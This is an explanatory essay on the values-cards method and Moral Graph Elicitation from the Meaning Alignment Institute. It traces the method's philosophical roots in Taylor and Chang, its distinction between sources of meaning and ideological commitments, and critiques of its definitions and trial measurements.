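# Eliciting the values beneath stated preferences: values cards and sources of meaning

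## Preferences, values and where this approach came from

A values card is a short written record of something a person cares about when making a certain kind of choice. To produce one, an interviewer starts from what the person says they want, asks about choices they have made, and works back to what mattered to them in those choices. Joe Edelman and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, which he co-founded, developed the method. They think people who disagree about politics often agree on many of the things that matter to them underneath. The interview is meant to reveal this agreement by separating two kinds of "values": sources of meaning, which are ways of acting or attending that a person finds meaningful in themselves, and ideological commitments, which are slogans, rules and visions of how other people or society should live.

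The method grew out of dissatisfaction with using preferences as evidence of what people care about, as economists, website designers and most AI researchers do.

### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices, such as purchases, clicks or votes. In *Which Option is Best for Me?*, DesRoches describes a hungry man, Emmett, who can afford either a slice of cake or a piece of fruit. Suppose Emmett tells a friend he wants the fruit, then buys the cake. His stated preference is for fruit, but an economist who sees only the purchase would infer a preference for cake. DesRoches attributes to many neoclassical economists the view that whatever Emmett chooses is his best option.

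There are decent reasons to trust what people buy over what they say. People often say one thing and do another, and Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that psychologists have studied this gap since at least 1934. Edelman (draft, June 2021) presents the case for revealed preference fairly before he attacks it. Purchases and votes leave records that others can check. They reflect local circumstances that no outside expert knows about, and people often make these choices in private. Anyone who overrules them also risks looking paternalistic. So economists have used preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, and welfare as a standard for judging policy. Designers add up clicks, views and purchases into "engagement metrics" and judge a product by the total.

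The record of a choice looks the same whatever produced it. A purchase based on a false belief about the product, for instance, looks the same as an informed one. In Edelman's examples, Carla buys a car because there is no local transit, and this counts as a preference for cars. Dan gives in to social pressure or a manipulative advert and regrets it later, but his choice counts as a preference too. Alex wants to move to another city, but only if his friends come along. Nobody manages to organise the move, so they all reveal a preference for staying.

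Asking people what they want solves part of this problem, since Carla could say she would rather take a bus. But Li points out that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, and somebody who has stopped hoping for something may not mention it when asked.

Economists already knew this. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, begins with the 1938 paper in which Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, and quotes Samuelson's warning that nothing in it had any bearing on welfare economics, except to reveal confusion in the older theory. According to Edelman, critics of revealed preference had been right for decades but had not displaced it, because they had no other source of information about people that was as detailed and widely applicable.

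### What a first answer can be

The main reason not to simply ask people for their values is that they answer with all sorts of other things. In one question from its main trial, for example, the institute asked members of the public what ChatGPT should consider when replying to a user who says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and wants to know what to do.

When a user asks an AI model whether to have an abortion, one person might want the model to steer her away from it, which is a preference about the outcome. Another might want her to be on speaking terms with her parents by the end of the month, which is a goal. "Follow the word of the religious leader" is a rule, and "my body, my choice" is a slogan. "Freedom" and "tradition" sound more like values, but Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, consider such words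 too vague to be much help in deciding whether a particular reply is good. They use "value" only for something that a person attends to when making a choice and that matters to that person beyond its usefulness for that choice.

*OpenAI x DFT*, the institute's own report on the trial, has the clearest example of moving from a stated preference to the value beneath it. A participant answers that the girl should talk to the local religious leader. That is closer to a rule than a value, so the interviewer looks for the reason behind it, which may be that the participant wants her to have wise mentors, real people who can advise her well. An atheist could not accept the rule but could easily share the wish for good mentors. And if the religious leader gives terrible advice, someone following the rule would still send her to him, while someone who wanted her to have good mentors would choose somebody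 else.

The example is an illustration, though, not a transcript, and the report says "maybe" at the crucial point. Klingefjord and colleagues set the religious-leader rule beside a very similar criterion, whether the chatbot can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience, and they say the criterion came from a real participant. But they don't show one person moving from the rule to the criterion. Somebody else could give the same first answer because they believe the religious leader has authority over the question, and "wise mentors" would miss that person's point entirely.

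The same mixture appears when a project collects statements from the public and lets people vote on them. Klingefjord and colleagues list some of the statements that emerged as shared values from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier attempt to write principles for a chatbot with public input. Their examples include that the AI should be fun, should not give advice, and should always do the right thing. An observer can learn very little from a vote for any of these about what the voter cares about, or whether the next voter meant the same thing.

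Values cards also differ from the ready-made card sorts that counsellors use. In the Personal Values Card Sort by William Miller and colleagues (2001), for example, a client sorts printed cards, each naming a value, into piles by importance. The wording of a values card comes from the interview, and the card lists what the person looks for when choosing rather than an ideal to rank.

### From product metrics to chatbots

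Clearer Thinking's 2024 podcast interview *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* describes Edelman as a philosopher, sociologist and entrepreneur who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and invented "meaning-based metrics" used at CouchSurfing, Facebook and Apple. That background helps explain why he targeted engagement metrics first.

In his undated early essay *What the Hell are Values Part 1*, Edelman complained that a person's values seemed much less concrete than their goals, plans or preferences, and that this vagueness was holding back everyone who wanted to rebuild economics or product design around values. A second early draft, *Two Things Oft Called Values*, from Values-Based Data Science & Design, separated "social visions" from "meaning nuggets", his first names for ideological commitments and sources of meaning. A more academic version, *Values,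 Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), replaced these drafts. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists it as added on 9 June 2021, but the draft is dated 6 August, so Edelman presumably kept revising it over the summer.

Edelman wanted the method used in welfare economics, recommender systems (the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees) and social choice (the study of how to turn many people's wishes into one decision). In all three, he proposed to keep counting choices, but only those that expressed the chooser's values. In his example, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because otherwise her children will not eat. If she was looking for any job that would feed them, he would not treat her choice as a preference for that employer. If anything, he says, she prefers a better situation.

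He acknowledged that people need more introspection and articulacy to provide this kind of information than to make a purchase or cast a vote, and that the information is much harder to verify. He also said he was not proposing to run such interviews on the scale that welfare calculations would need. He hoped that hundreds of manual interviews would teach people how to automate them, and that tens of thousands of automated interviews would then make it possible to infer values from other data. The appendix meant to hold a sample interview contains only a placeholder.

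The theory drew on some informal practice. Edelman told Clearer Thinking that during the COVID-19 pandemic he had a group on a Zoom call argue about COVID policy, and they soon split into camps and distrusted one another. He then asked the same people what they found meaningful about living through the period, such as keeping their grandparents safe, and half an hour later they were brainstorming ways to help each other. This is his own recollection of a session without a comparison group, and strangers may warm to each other over a long call whatever the topic.

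By 2023 language models could hold the conversation, and OpenAI was giving grants for experiments in democratic input to AI. The Meaning Alignment Institute won one. Its announcement, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, describes a different purpose from the 2021 drafts. The institute feared a world full of models that each obey whoever runs them. Political parties would tune theirs to enrage voters, and armies and hedge funds would replace staff who sometimes refuse an order with "artificial sociopaths" that never do. The institute proposed a widely shared model that acts on human values and can push back on an instruction. It argued that the public would accept such a model only if people could recognise their own values in it, which required a way to collect values from very large numbers of people.

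The post promised results in October. The trial with 500 Americans followed, with GPT-4 as the interviewer, and by 29 March 2024 the institute had released the paper by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman. They divide aligning AI with human values into three parts: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into something a developer can train a model on, and training the model. They attempt the first two with a procedure they call Moral Graph Elicitation. The people who designed the method also ran and reported its main trial, and Lowe did most of his share of the work while he was a researcher at OpenAI, which funded it. That is common enough in a young field, but it is a reason to look closely at how they measured success.

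In the 2024 podcast, Edelman still wanted to revise voting and markets along the same lines. Li describes a 2025 follow-up in which he and his co-authors argue for "thick" models of values, which include a justification, over "thin" ones, which don't.

### How AI researchers had treated values

Developers usually fit a language model to people's preferences by having raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the assumption behind this method, which is that a system aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system aligned with many should do the same for their preferences in aggregate. They argue against treating preferences as basic. Klingefjord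 and colleagues claimed that, to their knowledge, no existing work in AI alignment had defined values in a form that people can understand, that is clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and that offers some way of reconciling different people's values.

That is a sweeping claim from people with an alternative to offer, but a later review of papers lends it some support. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, a team led from Google Research, took four heavily cited papers on training language models and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two annotators then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

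The annotators found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. The missing definitions seem to have surprised the annotators. Their first list of questions did not ask whether a paper defined values, because they had assumed that papers on value alignment would. They added the question after a first pass.

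The percentages may not be fully reliable. The annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. They did better on preferences versus principles, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. The sampling probably skews the result too, because all four starting papers belong to the tradition of training models on human comparisons, and papers that cite them are likely to discuss preferences. The 82% describes that tradition fairly well but shouldn't be applied to all writing about AI and values. The 79% is harder to dismiss, since the team had already removed papers that barely discussed values.

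The review supports Edelman and his colleagues' complaint, but not necessarily their remedy. Smart and colleagues also fault the field for drawing values from individuals instead of communities, and for using language models to do work that people used to do. Each values card comes from one person, in a conversation guided by a language model.

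## Values defined as what a person attends to in a choice

Edelman and his colleagues took their idea of a value largely from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, particularly his concept of strong evaluation. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces the term to Taylor's 1976 essay "Responsibility for Self". Taylor noticed that people can ask not only which of two things they want more, but also which is worthier to want. To judge worth, they need words like noble and base, or courageous and cowardly. He called someone who only compares the strength of their desires a simple weigher.

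Suppose a woman has promised to visit a friend in hospital but would rather stay at home. If she is a simple weigher, she compares the comfort of staying at home with the awkwardness of cancelling, and she cancels if the comfort matters more to her. A strong evaluator might want to stay at home just as much and still think it would be shabby to do so. For Taylor, judgements like this help define the kind of person someone is or wants to be. He also thought that putting them into words partly shapes them, which critics of the interview can use as an argument against it.

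Some people may not evaluate this way. The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston have offered possible counterexamples to Taylor's view, and Laitinen defends Taylor against them in *Human agents as strong evaluators*. If some people choose by simple weighing, an interviewer looking for values beneath their preferences might find only more preferences.

Following Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues require that a value matter beyond its usefulness for the choice at hand. In their example, someone chooses a restaurant in order to reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, but this criterion isn't a value because it has nothing to do with what the person wants to honour or cherish. The restaurant also has to allow the intimacy that the person values in a friendship, and this criterion is a value. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the line between intrinsic and instrumental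 is "a bit vague" and leave its defence to others.

### How different values fit together

The most intimate restaurant may also be expensive, or far for the friend to travel. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how anyone can correctly weigh such different things against each other. She suggests that a "more comprehensive value" contains them as parts and determines how much each one counts.

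In one of Chang's examples, a philosophy department has one graduate place left. Alyssa has flair and originality but writes a little unclearly, while Bertrand is slightly clearer but has little flair. Most people would pick Alyssa. Chang thinks they can do so because they understand philosophical promise, which includes flair, originality and clarity but gives clarity less weight.

One alternative is that values simply interact, as physical forces do. The low price of a cheese sandwich matters more to someone with twenty dollars than to someone with fifty, and Chang objects that this view would make every such difference a separate brute fact. Another alternative is that a principle or purpose determines how much each value matters. But "get the best philosopher" only helps a committee that already has some idea of what makes a philosopher good.

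Chang argues that many comprehensive values have no name. She imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing their bosses' behaviour. They can agree that demanding sexual favours is worse than treating predatory behaviour as a joke, even though they don't yet have the term "sexual harassment". In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she uses nameless values to explain how people can rationally settle conflicts between morality and self-interest.

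Chang doesn't claim to know what holds a comprehensive value together. She compares such a value to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, and calls it a deep mystery why some values fit together this way and others don't. For example, nobody would know how to begin ranking a corkscrew's usefulness against the beauty of an equation and the taste of sea urchin sushi. Someone could invent a formula for combining them, but the result would be what she calls a "Frankenstein" value. With a genuine value, a person who weighs the parts differently can be mistaken. Okapal, in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*, finds her defence of the view unconvincing.

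Klingefjord and colleagues use Chang to explain how one value can be wiser than another. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. A might clarify what mattered about B, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain, or it might balance B against something else, as when someone learns when to put honesty before tact. Chang supports the balancing part, but she gives less support to their narrow definition of a value, because she counts rights, duties and obligations as values too.

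Edelman also draws on the philosopher David Velleman, whose *Practical Reflection* (1989) argues, roughly, that people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to act in ways that make sense to them. Edelman sees this as similar to his own suggestion that a person's identity consists largely of what they regularly look for.

### Where the options came from

Taylor's account gives an interviewer little idea of what to ask. Edelman tries to fix this by working back two steps from the recorded choice, starting with how the person found the options.

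His example is making a witty remark to colleagues, which he chooses over his second-best quip or saying nothing. But he only had those options because he had earlier started looking for witty things to say, trying out phrases in his head and testing situations for a funny angle. He calls this habit of looking an attentional policy, and thinks that adopting it was the bigger choice and reveals more about him. Shoppers differ in the same way, since some look first at price and others at quality or durability. He suggests that much of what people call personality might consist of such policies.

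An interviewer can check whether someone has the policy they claim. A man who says he tries to be vulnerable with friends should be able to remember recent chances to do it, including some he didn't take. He should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman says he doesn't try to be vulnerable with his dad, or when giving a stranger directions. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this makes values somewhat harder to fake, because people only learn what to look for by acting on a value regularly.

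Edelman also thinks that attentional policies reveal real priorities, as purchases do, because people can't attend to everything at once. When he talks, he would like to be kind, tactful, precise and inspiring, and to move like a dancer. But if he is looking for something witty to say, he will miss chances to do most of these things.

### A means or a part of living well

People also attend to many things they don't care about for their own sake. Edelman next asks what kind of judgement led someone to adopt a policy, and compares three cases. A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash. An employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. A third person has decided to be more honest with friends after telling one of them about a struggle. Since then, the friendship has felt closer, it has been easier to think of what to say, and the friend has been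 unexpectedly helpful.

All three policies bring benefits. The driver and the employee adopt theirs to get a particular result, which Edelman calls an instrumental judgement. The person who opened up to a friend treats the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, which Edelman calls a constitutive judgement. He argues that constitutive judgements save effort because someone who has concluded that honesty belongs in friendship doesn't have to weigh its benefits and drawbacks before every conversation.

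Edelman offers four ways to tell a constitutive attentional policy from an instrumental one. Applied to his three cases, they should produce roughly these answers:

| Question | Watching the road | Careful speech at work | Honesty with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the reasons few or diffuse? | One: staying alive | One: keeping the job | Several loosely connected ones, probably with more to discover |
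| Would the person drop the policy if it made no difference to those benefits? | Yes, and look at something else | Yes, and speak more freely | No |
| Would they let a clone do it for them? | Gladly | Gladly | No, they would want to do it themselves |
| Where is their attention while they do it? | Partly on whether they are staying safe | Partly on whether the job is secure | Wholly on being honest |

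Edelman says he has found that these conditions "almost always coincide". He gives no data and doesn't say how many people he asked or what the exceptions looked like. The exceptions matter because an interviewer needs to know what to do when the answers conflict.

It is easy to think of cases that conflict with defining values as what a person attends to in a choice. An experienced driver may give the road her full attention and not think about her survival, yet she would happily let a machine drive. Someone being honest with a friend may watch how the friend is taking it, and most people would call that considerate.

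The clone question has a more serious problem. Suppose a man checks every evening whether his elderly neighbour has eaten. He would be delighted if somebody else cooked for her, or if she no longer needed him. By Edelman's test his checking is only a means to an end, though it may be the first thing he mentions when someone asks what matters to him. Edelman could reply that the interviewer should keep asking, because the man might turn out to value caring for people in person. That will be true of some people, but others just want the neighbour to be fed.

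By 2024 the definition had changed slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues define an attentional policy as a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. They call it constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. An interviewer no longer has to establish how someone came to adopt a policy, which helps in a short conversation. But the interviewer has to rely more on how that person sees the policy now.

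### Why call these policies values?

Edelman answers with a story about hiring. He used to choose colleagues for their brilliance, effectiveness and sense of play. Then he noticed that he and one colleague were excited about taking part in the same long-term trends, and this felt meaningful. He began looking for that shared excitement in other people, and his teams seemed to stay together longer. He says he would still hire this way even if he knew his teams wouldn't stay together longer.

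Edelman thinks he gained a value in the ordinary sense of the word, something that feels right and meaningful while he is doing it. Constitutive policies also match what people mean by "the values of science". A scientist may pursue the truth passionately because that is part of doing science, and also chase citations to get tenure, but only pursuing the truth would count as one of the scientist's values. So Edelman hopes a list of constitutive policies would show what keeps an institution going and leave out what its members do only because of bad incentives. He sets ideological commitments aside.

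### When a choice is meaningful

A meaningful choice is one in which constitutive policies play a major part. In Edelman's example, Janet took a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com to feed her children, and she says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman thinks it is too early to say whether she was acting on her values, though a sympathetic listener might decide that she was.

The interviewer first checks whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for Janet by asking when it is important and how she decided that it was. The interviewer then asks what led her to each option she considered. Edelman would expect a wide variety of options if she had been looking for ways to take responsibility. She might have thought about moving in with her sister or retraining. He would expect a narrower list, perhaps just a few job openings, if she had been looking for anything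 that would feed the family. He would count her choice as an expression of her values only if taking responsibility had guided the search.

So Janet could hold the value sincerely and still make a choice that doesn't express it. This is a strength of the theory, because people often describe what they had to do in terms of what they believe in. But the length and variety of her list also depend on what was available. If she lives in a small town with one employer and no relatives nearby, she could look hard for ways to take responsibility and still find only one. Someone with savings would probably have a longer list, so the method could treat richer people's choices as more meaningful.

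Edelman might accept this, since he wants to record how circumstances prevent people from living by their values. He suggests asking people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different, and using their answers as evidence about the choices society offers. He isn't sure how to include those answers in a welfare calculation.

### Three people's honesty

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. They use honesty to show why a single word isn't enough to identify a value. Their three example cards could all be labeled "honesty", but by this definition they record three different values.

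The "Epistemic Humility" card lists doubts about a claim that come from the limits of one's methods, and the clarity that comes from separating facts from speculation. The "Honest Exchange" card is about being understood, so it lists precise phrasing and openings for the other person to share what they know. A person guided by the "Embodied Authenticity" card attends to bodily sensations of openness or constriction, and looks for chances to speak from the heart even when it feels risky.

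If a friend asked whether her new café was likely to succeed, a person with the first card might explain how little anyone can predict about new businesses. Someone with "Honest Exchange" might ask what she had learned from her customers, and someone with "Embodied Authenticity" might admit to a bad feeling about it. All three would be honest, but a developer who told a chatbot to "be honest" would not know which reply to expect.

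In a talk about the method, Klingefjord told listeners to ignore the title and description at the top of a card, which are generated and not very important. He said the list of policies underneath makes it easy to tell whether two people share a value.

It may be hard to tell where one value ends and another begins, because one person could attend to everything on all three cards in a single difficult conversation. It isn't clear how often people must use policies together before the policies form one value, so whoever writes the card has to decide. A writer who prefers short lists will find more values than one who prefers long ones. Two people could also easily differ over what "Embodied Authenticity" means by a sense of settledness when words and actions align with "my truth", though Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the policies are never "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

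### What comes to mind before a choice

Independent work in psychology supports the idea that something important happens before a choice. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that people don't begin a decision by listing everything they could do, such as standing on their heads or buying seven cans of tomatoes. The options that occur to them already reflect some evaluation.

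In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied how those few options come to mind. They propose that people call up options using "cached" value, a rough memory of how good each option has been in the past, and then choose among them by working out what would suit the present situation. They ran nine experiments and analysed the answers of 3,972 people in the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues cite this work as part of the basis for their account of values.

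In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed every food they had thought of, including those they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it fitted the doctor's orders.

People mostly thought of foods they liked. They rated 66% of the foods they thought of above the middle of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For fit with the doctor's restrictions, they rated 49% above the middle and 33% below. Of the foods they finally chose, 85% scored above the middle for fit, and general liking had no clear effect on which food they picked from their list. People's usual tastes therefore strongly influenced which foods they considered, but they chose among those foods by how well they fit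 the restrictions.

People may simply remember some foods more easily than others, which could affect the dinner results, so Morris and colleagues ran further experiments with the months of the year. They gave each month a random number of points, which participants learned through 132 choices between pairs of months. Participants then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task in which the points were useless. Months worth more points still came to mind slightly more often, but they were no more likely to be the final answer. The effect on which months came to mind held up in a preregistered repeat. In a larger experiment, it appeared when participants had gained points from the months but not when they had lost points.

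People couldn't easily suppress this tendency. When asked which dinner they would least like someone to cook for them, participants often thought of foods they liked. They did so over six times as often as participants choosing their favourite dinner thought of foods they disliked. A similar experiment with months suggested the same tendency, but Morris and colleagues call that result preliminary because only one of its two rounds of data showed a significant effect.

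These experiments support Edelman's first step. What people consider and what they finally choose depend on different things, so a record of choices alone doesn't capture both. But the experiments don't show that attentional policies determine what people consider. The months came to mind because of past rewards, and participants hadn't decided that looking for a particular month was part of living well. Edelman describes a policy that a person adopts and could explain, whereas Morris and colleagues describe something closer to a habit of thought. They add that other things, including memory, personality and cultural norms, also shape the options people consider, so policies of Edelman's kind might too.

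The results also cast some doubt on his claim that the search reveals more about a person than the final choice does. In the dental experiment, people applied what they knew about the situation mainly when choosing, and what came to mind first was often just what they usually liked. If Janet could think only of vacancies, that might be because she had always solved money problems by finding a job. An interviewer would need to ask why she accepted or rejected each option as well as how she came to think of it.

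Janet's memory might also be incomplete. Morris and colleagues asked participants about a decision they had made moments earlier, and still warned that people may not remember all the options they considered. Janet would have to remember a job search that could have lasted weeks.

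## Sources of meaning and ideological commitments

People often use the word "values" for their beliefs about how everybody should live. Edelman's definition leaves these beliefs out, and he explains why in the early draft from his online textbook, Values-Based Data Science & Design. A man who says "Make America Great Again" has taken a side in a political fight, and people on the other side will argue with him. Edelman thinks people would argue much less if the man said instead that he finds something meaningful in small-town community, and that it is disappearing.

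The slogan expresses an ideological commitment, and the remark about small towns describes a source of meaning. Edelman says people often have one without the other, and that sources of meaning are more central to what people experience as meaningful.

The remark about small towns is still somewhat political, since anyone who hears that they are disappearing may ask who is to blame. But a listener who disagrees with the man about immigration could easily understand what he misses. The listener also can't tell from the remark which policies he supports. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, made a similar point to Edelman about "My Body, My Choice". He said Edelman's rewording removed the conclusion that abortion is or isn't okay, and Edelman agreed that this was important.

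An interviewer can't work out someone's value from that slogan alone, because it can be reworded in more than one way. *OpenAI x DFT* suggests that the underlying value may be acknowledging that people have to live with their decisions. On the podcast, Edelman said it was partly that people know things about their own lives that others don't, and grow by wrestling with their own choices. A chatbot following the first value might ask a pregnant girl how she would feel in five years, while one following the second might mostly help her think.

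*OpenAI x DFT* also argues that ideological commitments make disagreement look deeper than it is. It describes the World Values Survey, which asks 60,000 people whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." The survey doesn't ask what ways of living become possible for them through faith or science. The institute thinks people might agree much more about that, but it didn't put the question to the survey's respondents.

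### Andrew's honesty

Edelman's main illustration is Andrew, who believes that widespread dishonesty is undermining democracy and civil society. On Monday, Andrew denounces lies and tries to set an example of honesty wherever he goes. This feels meaningful to him, and he discovers it also changes his mood and his relationships. By Tuesday, the threat to society is no longer a strong reason for him to be honest. He thinks less about setting an example and is honest for various reasons of his own.

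Edelman describes this as a move from theory to experience. On Monday, Andrew imagines honesty as part of a good future life, and by Tuesday it is part of the life he is living. His reasons also change. Edelman calls them "pointy" on Monday, because they all rest on one theory about saving democracy. By Tuesday they are "round", and Andrew may feel he has barely begun to discover them.

In a later draft, Edelman (2021) replaces these shapes with a chain and a star. Andrew's Monday reasoning is a chain, because his honesty has to spread to other people and then save democracy. If either hypothesis is false, he loses his reason for being honest. The reasons behind a source of meaning form a star, pointing in many directions without depending on one another, like the diffuse reasons for a constitutive policy. To collect sources of meaning without ideological commitments, Edelman advises keeping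 only the policies that have a star of reasons.

The distinction also matters because attention is limited. For more on this, the institute refers readers to *Crowding Out*, a chapter in the textbook *Values-Based Data Science & Design* about how attending to one thing can stop a person attending to another. In its opening example, fear of rejection crowds out courage and honesty. An ideological commitment could presumably do the same. If Andrew is wondering on Monday whether his honesty is setting a good example, he has less attention left for what he wants to tell his friend.

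But the shape of someone's reasons doesn't always show whether they are talking about their own life or about society. A farmer who has spent thirty years on a town council might have dozens of loosely connected reasons, all from experience, for thinking that small towns should govern themselves. This is a vision of how people should live, but the reasons for it form a star. Edelman seems to allow for such cases, because he says only that social visions "in general" produce chains.

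Andrew could also keep his theory on Tuesday. Many people are honest both because it improves their friendships and because they think democracy depends on it. Edelman's test would count honesty as a source of meaning for them, which seems right, but they would still have the ideological commitment.

### What made Monday meaningful

Andrew would say that Monday was meaningful too, which is awkward for Edelman's argument that meaning doesn't come from social visions. Edelman answers that the day was meaningful because of another policy Andrew already had on Monday, which was to take action and grapple with the biggest problem he sees in the world.

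He would check by asking Andrew about two kinds of occasion:

- Can Andrew remember acting on his vision of honesty without feeling that he was grappling with the biggest problem he sees? Were those times less meaningful?
- Has he ever grappled with that problem in a way that had nothing to do with honesty, or with any vision at all? Was it still meaningful? Edelman imagines him going to the library to research a new way to take action, without a clear vision of what it would be.

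If Andrew answers yes, Edelman takes this as a sign that the meaning came from the policy of grappling with big problems.

Andrew's answers could count against the theory. He might say that correcting a small lie felt meaningful even when he had no sense of tackling anything big, simply because he believed in honesty for everyone. Or he might say that the library was tedious until he saw how his reading could help democracy. Either answer would suggest that the vision mattered. Edelman doesn't say what he would conclude from such an answer.

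If someone says that a vision feels meaningful, Edelman could explain the answer away by finding another policy, such as "standing up for what I believe". But if an interviewer can always add a policy in this way, no answer can be evidence against his view.

Another difficulty with the second question is that Andrew may never have grappled with the problem without any vision. To see something as the biggest problem in the world, he needs some idea of what the world should be like. In the library he doesn't know what to do yet, but he presumably knows what he wants to fix.

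Edelman suggests a better test for readers who want to do the research themselves. The interviewer lists what a person attends to in each common situation in their life, keeping only policies that the person doesn't follow for a specific benefit. The interviewer then collects meaningful and meaningless times from the person's life, notes which policies the person could follow in each, and checks whether the person's goals and social visions explain the pattern as well as the policies do. If the interviewer finishes the list before hearing about the meaningful times, the theory has a real chance of failing. But Andrew is hypothetical, and the draft reports no results from real people.

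### Where the line falls

Edelman and his colleagues have defined ideological commitments in several ways. In 2021 Edelman defined a social vision as an idea of what is right for everyone or for a group, such as what a family should be like or how a father should behave.

In August 2023, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* added that "bad values" don't count as values, and gave "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" as examples. The interviewer is supposed to look for a more relatable motive, such as protecting one's community or taking control of one's situation, and the person has to agree that it captures what they meant. White supremacy clearly fits the 2021 definition of a social vision. "Making the suckers pay" doesn't, because a swindler may have no opinion about how society should work. If he only wants the money, the institute can exclude swindling because it is a means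 to an end. But if he thinks life would be worse without outwitting people, nothing in the definition of a constitutive attentional policy clearly rules this out.

By October 2023, the institute was using "ideological commitments" for rules and slogans, including "Talk to the local religious leader", which might come from someone with no wider vision of society. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues called a belief or statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another.

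They used different criteria to measure how ideological people's first answers were in the trial. They asked a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 5, and told it that a response is ideologically driven if it does the following:

- Repeats political slogans or stock arguments instead of dealing with the particular question
- Makes "strong normative judgments" about how other people live
- Tries to win over whoever reads it

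The prompt doesn't mention social orders or political arrangements, or say whether an answer has to meet all three criteria.

The answer that the model rated most ideological on the abortion question shows how much the definitions differ. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. The participant also wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder.

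| Definition of an ideological statement | Does the participant's answer fit? |
|---|---|
| A vision of what is right for everyone or for a group (2021) | Probably, if she thinks the same applies to other women |
| A rule or slogan (October 2023) | Yes, she gives the girl a rule |
| A statement that aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another (2024 paper) | Doubtful, because she mentions neither |
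| Echoes slogans, judges other people's lives, aims to persuade (rating prompt) | Yes, at least on judging and persuading |

Someone could believe everything in this answer and still oppose a legal ban on abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues might reply that calling abortion murder implies that the state should forbid it. The participant may well think so, but she didn't say it. A calm essay on why workers should elect their managers would fit the paper's definition much better, even if it contained no slogans and didn't judge how anyone lives.

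The prompt may also penalise people for answering the question, because it is hard to say how ChatGPT should advise the girl without some opinion about what would be good for her.

After the interview, the participant's answer became a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card's list of things to attend to includes actions that align with those beliefs. The card counts as a value because it records what someone attends to, but it is close to the kind of religious rule that the institute had called an ideological commitment a few months earlier.

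Scholars don't agree on what ideology is either. McGrath (2025), in *The Insidious Ambiguity of “Ideology”*, distinguishes three uses of the word. Marxists use it for rationalisations that serve somebody's interests, writers she calls prudentialists use it for pseudoscientific totalitarian zealotry, and social scientists use it for political outlooks. She argues that people have blended these into an everyday sense in which all thinking is ideological. The definition in the 2024 paper is probably closest to the social scientists' use, since it would cover most political opinions. The rating prompt seems to measure something more like zealotry, so two people with the same opinion could get very different scores depending on how forcefully they wrote.

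Edelman has also become less critical of ideological commitments. In the early draft, he complained that "bogus and attractive social visions" pollute politics. In the 2024 podcast, he said that people need political banners such as feminism or equality, and that it makes sense to fight over how things should work. He treated social norms separately, as expectations that apply to everyone, such as picking up litter. He thinks one word can combine a norm with a source of meaning. "Masculinity", for example, can refer both to how macho men ought to be and to something a man finds meaningful, such as living self-reliantly in the woods.

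### How someone comes to hold an ideology

In a short note on how values and ideologies are connected, Klingefjord and colleagues imagine someone who argues that flat organisations are good and hierarchical ones bad. This person might value hearing out people who have little power. Or they might value efficiency and think, like the economist Friedrich Hayek, that large hierarchies are inefficient. People with these two motives would agree about how to run a company, but their values cards would look quite different. The second kind of person might not get a card unless the interviewer kept asking, because people usually want efficiency for the sake of something else.

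People can also adopt an ideology without having any value that supports it. Klingefjord and colleagues say this can happen through peer pressure, or because people value something very different from what the ideology claims to be about, such as the feeling of sharing a cause with others. For example, someone might join a campaign against hierarchy mainly because they enjoy the meetings. The researchers conclude that it is possible to distinguish an ideological stance from the values that led to it, "if they exist".

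On the podcast, Edelman went further than the paper and called sources of meaning "the underlying reason" for political banners and norms. The paper's account is more believable, since most people can think of an opinion they picked up from their friends. *OpenAI x DFT* also concedes in a footnote that some rules have no value beneath them, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that really matters to the person.

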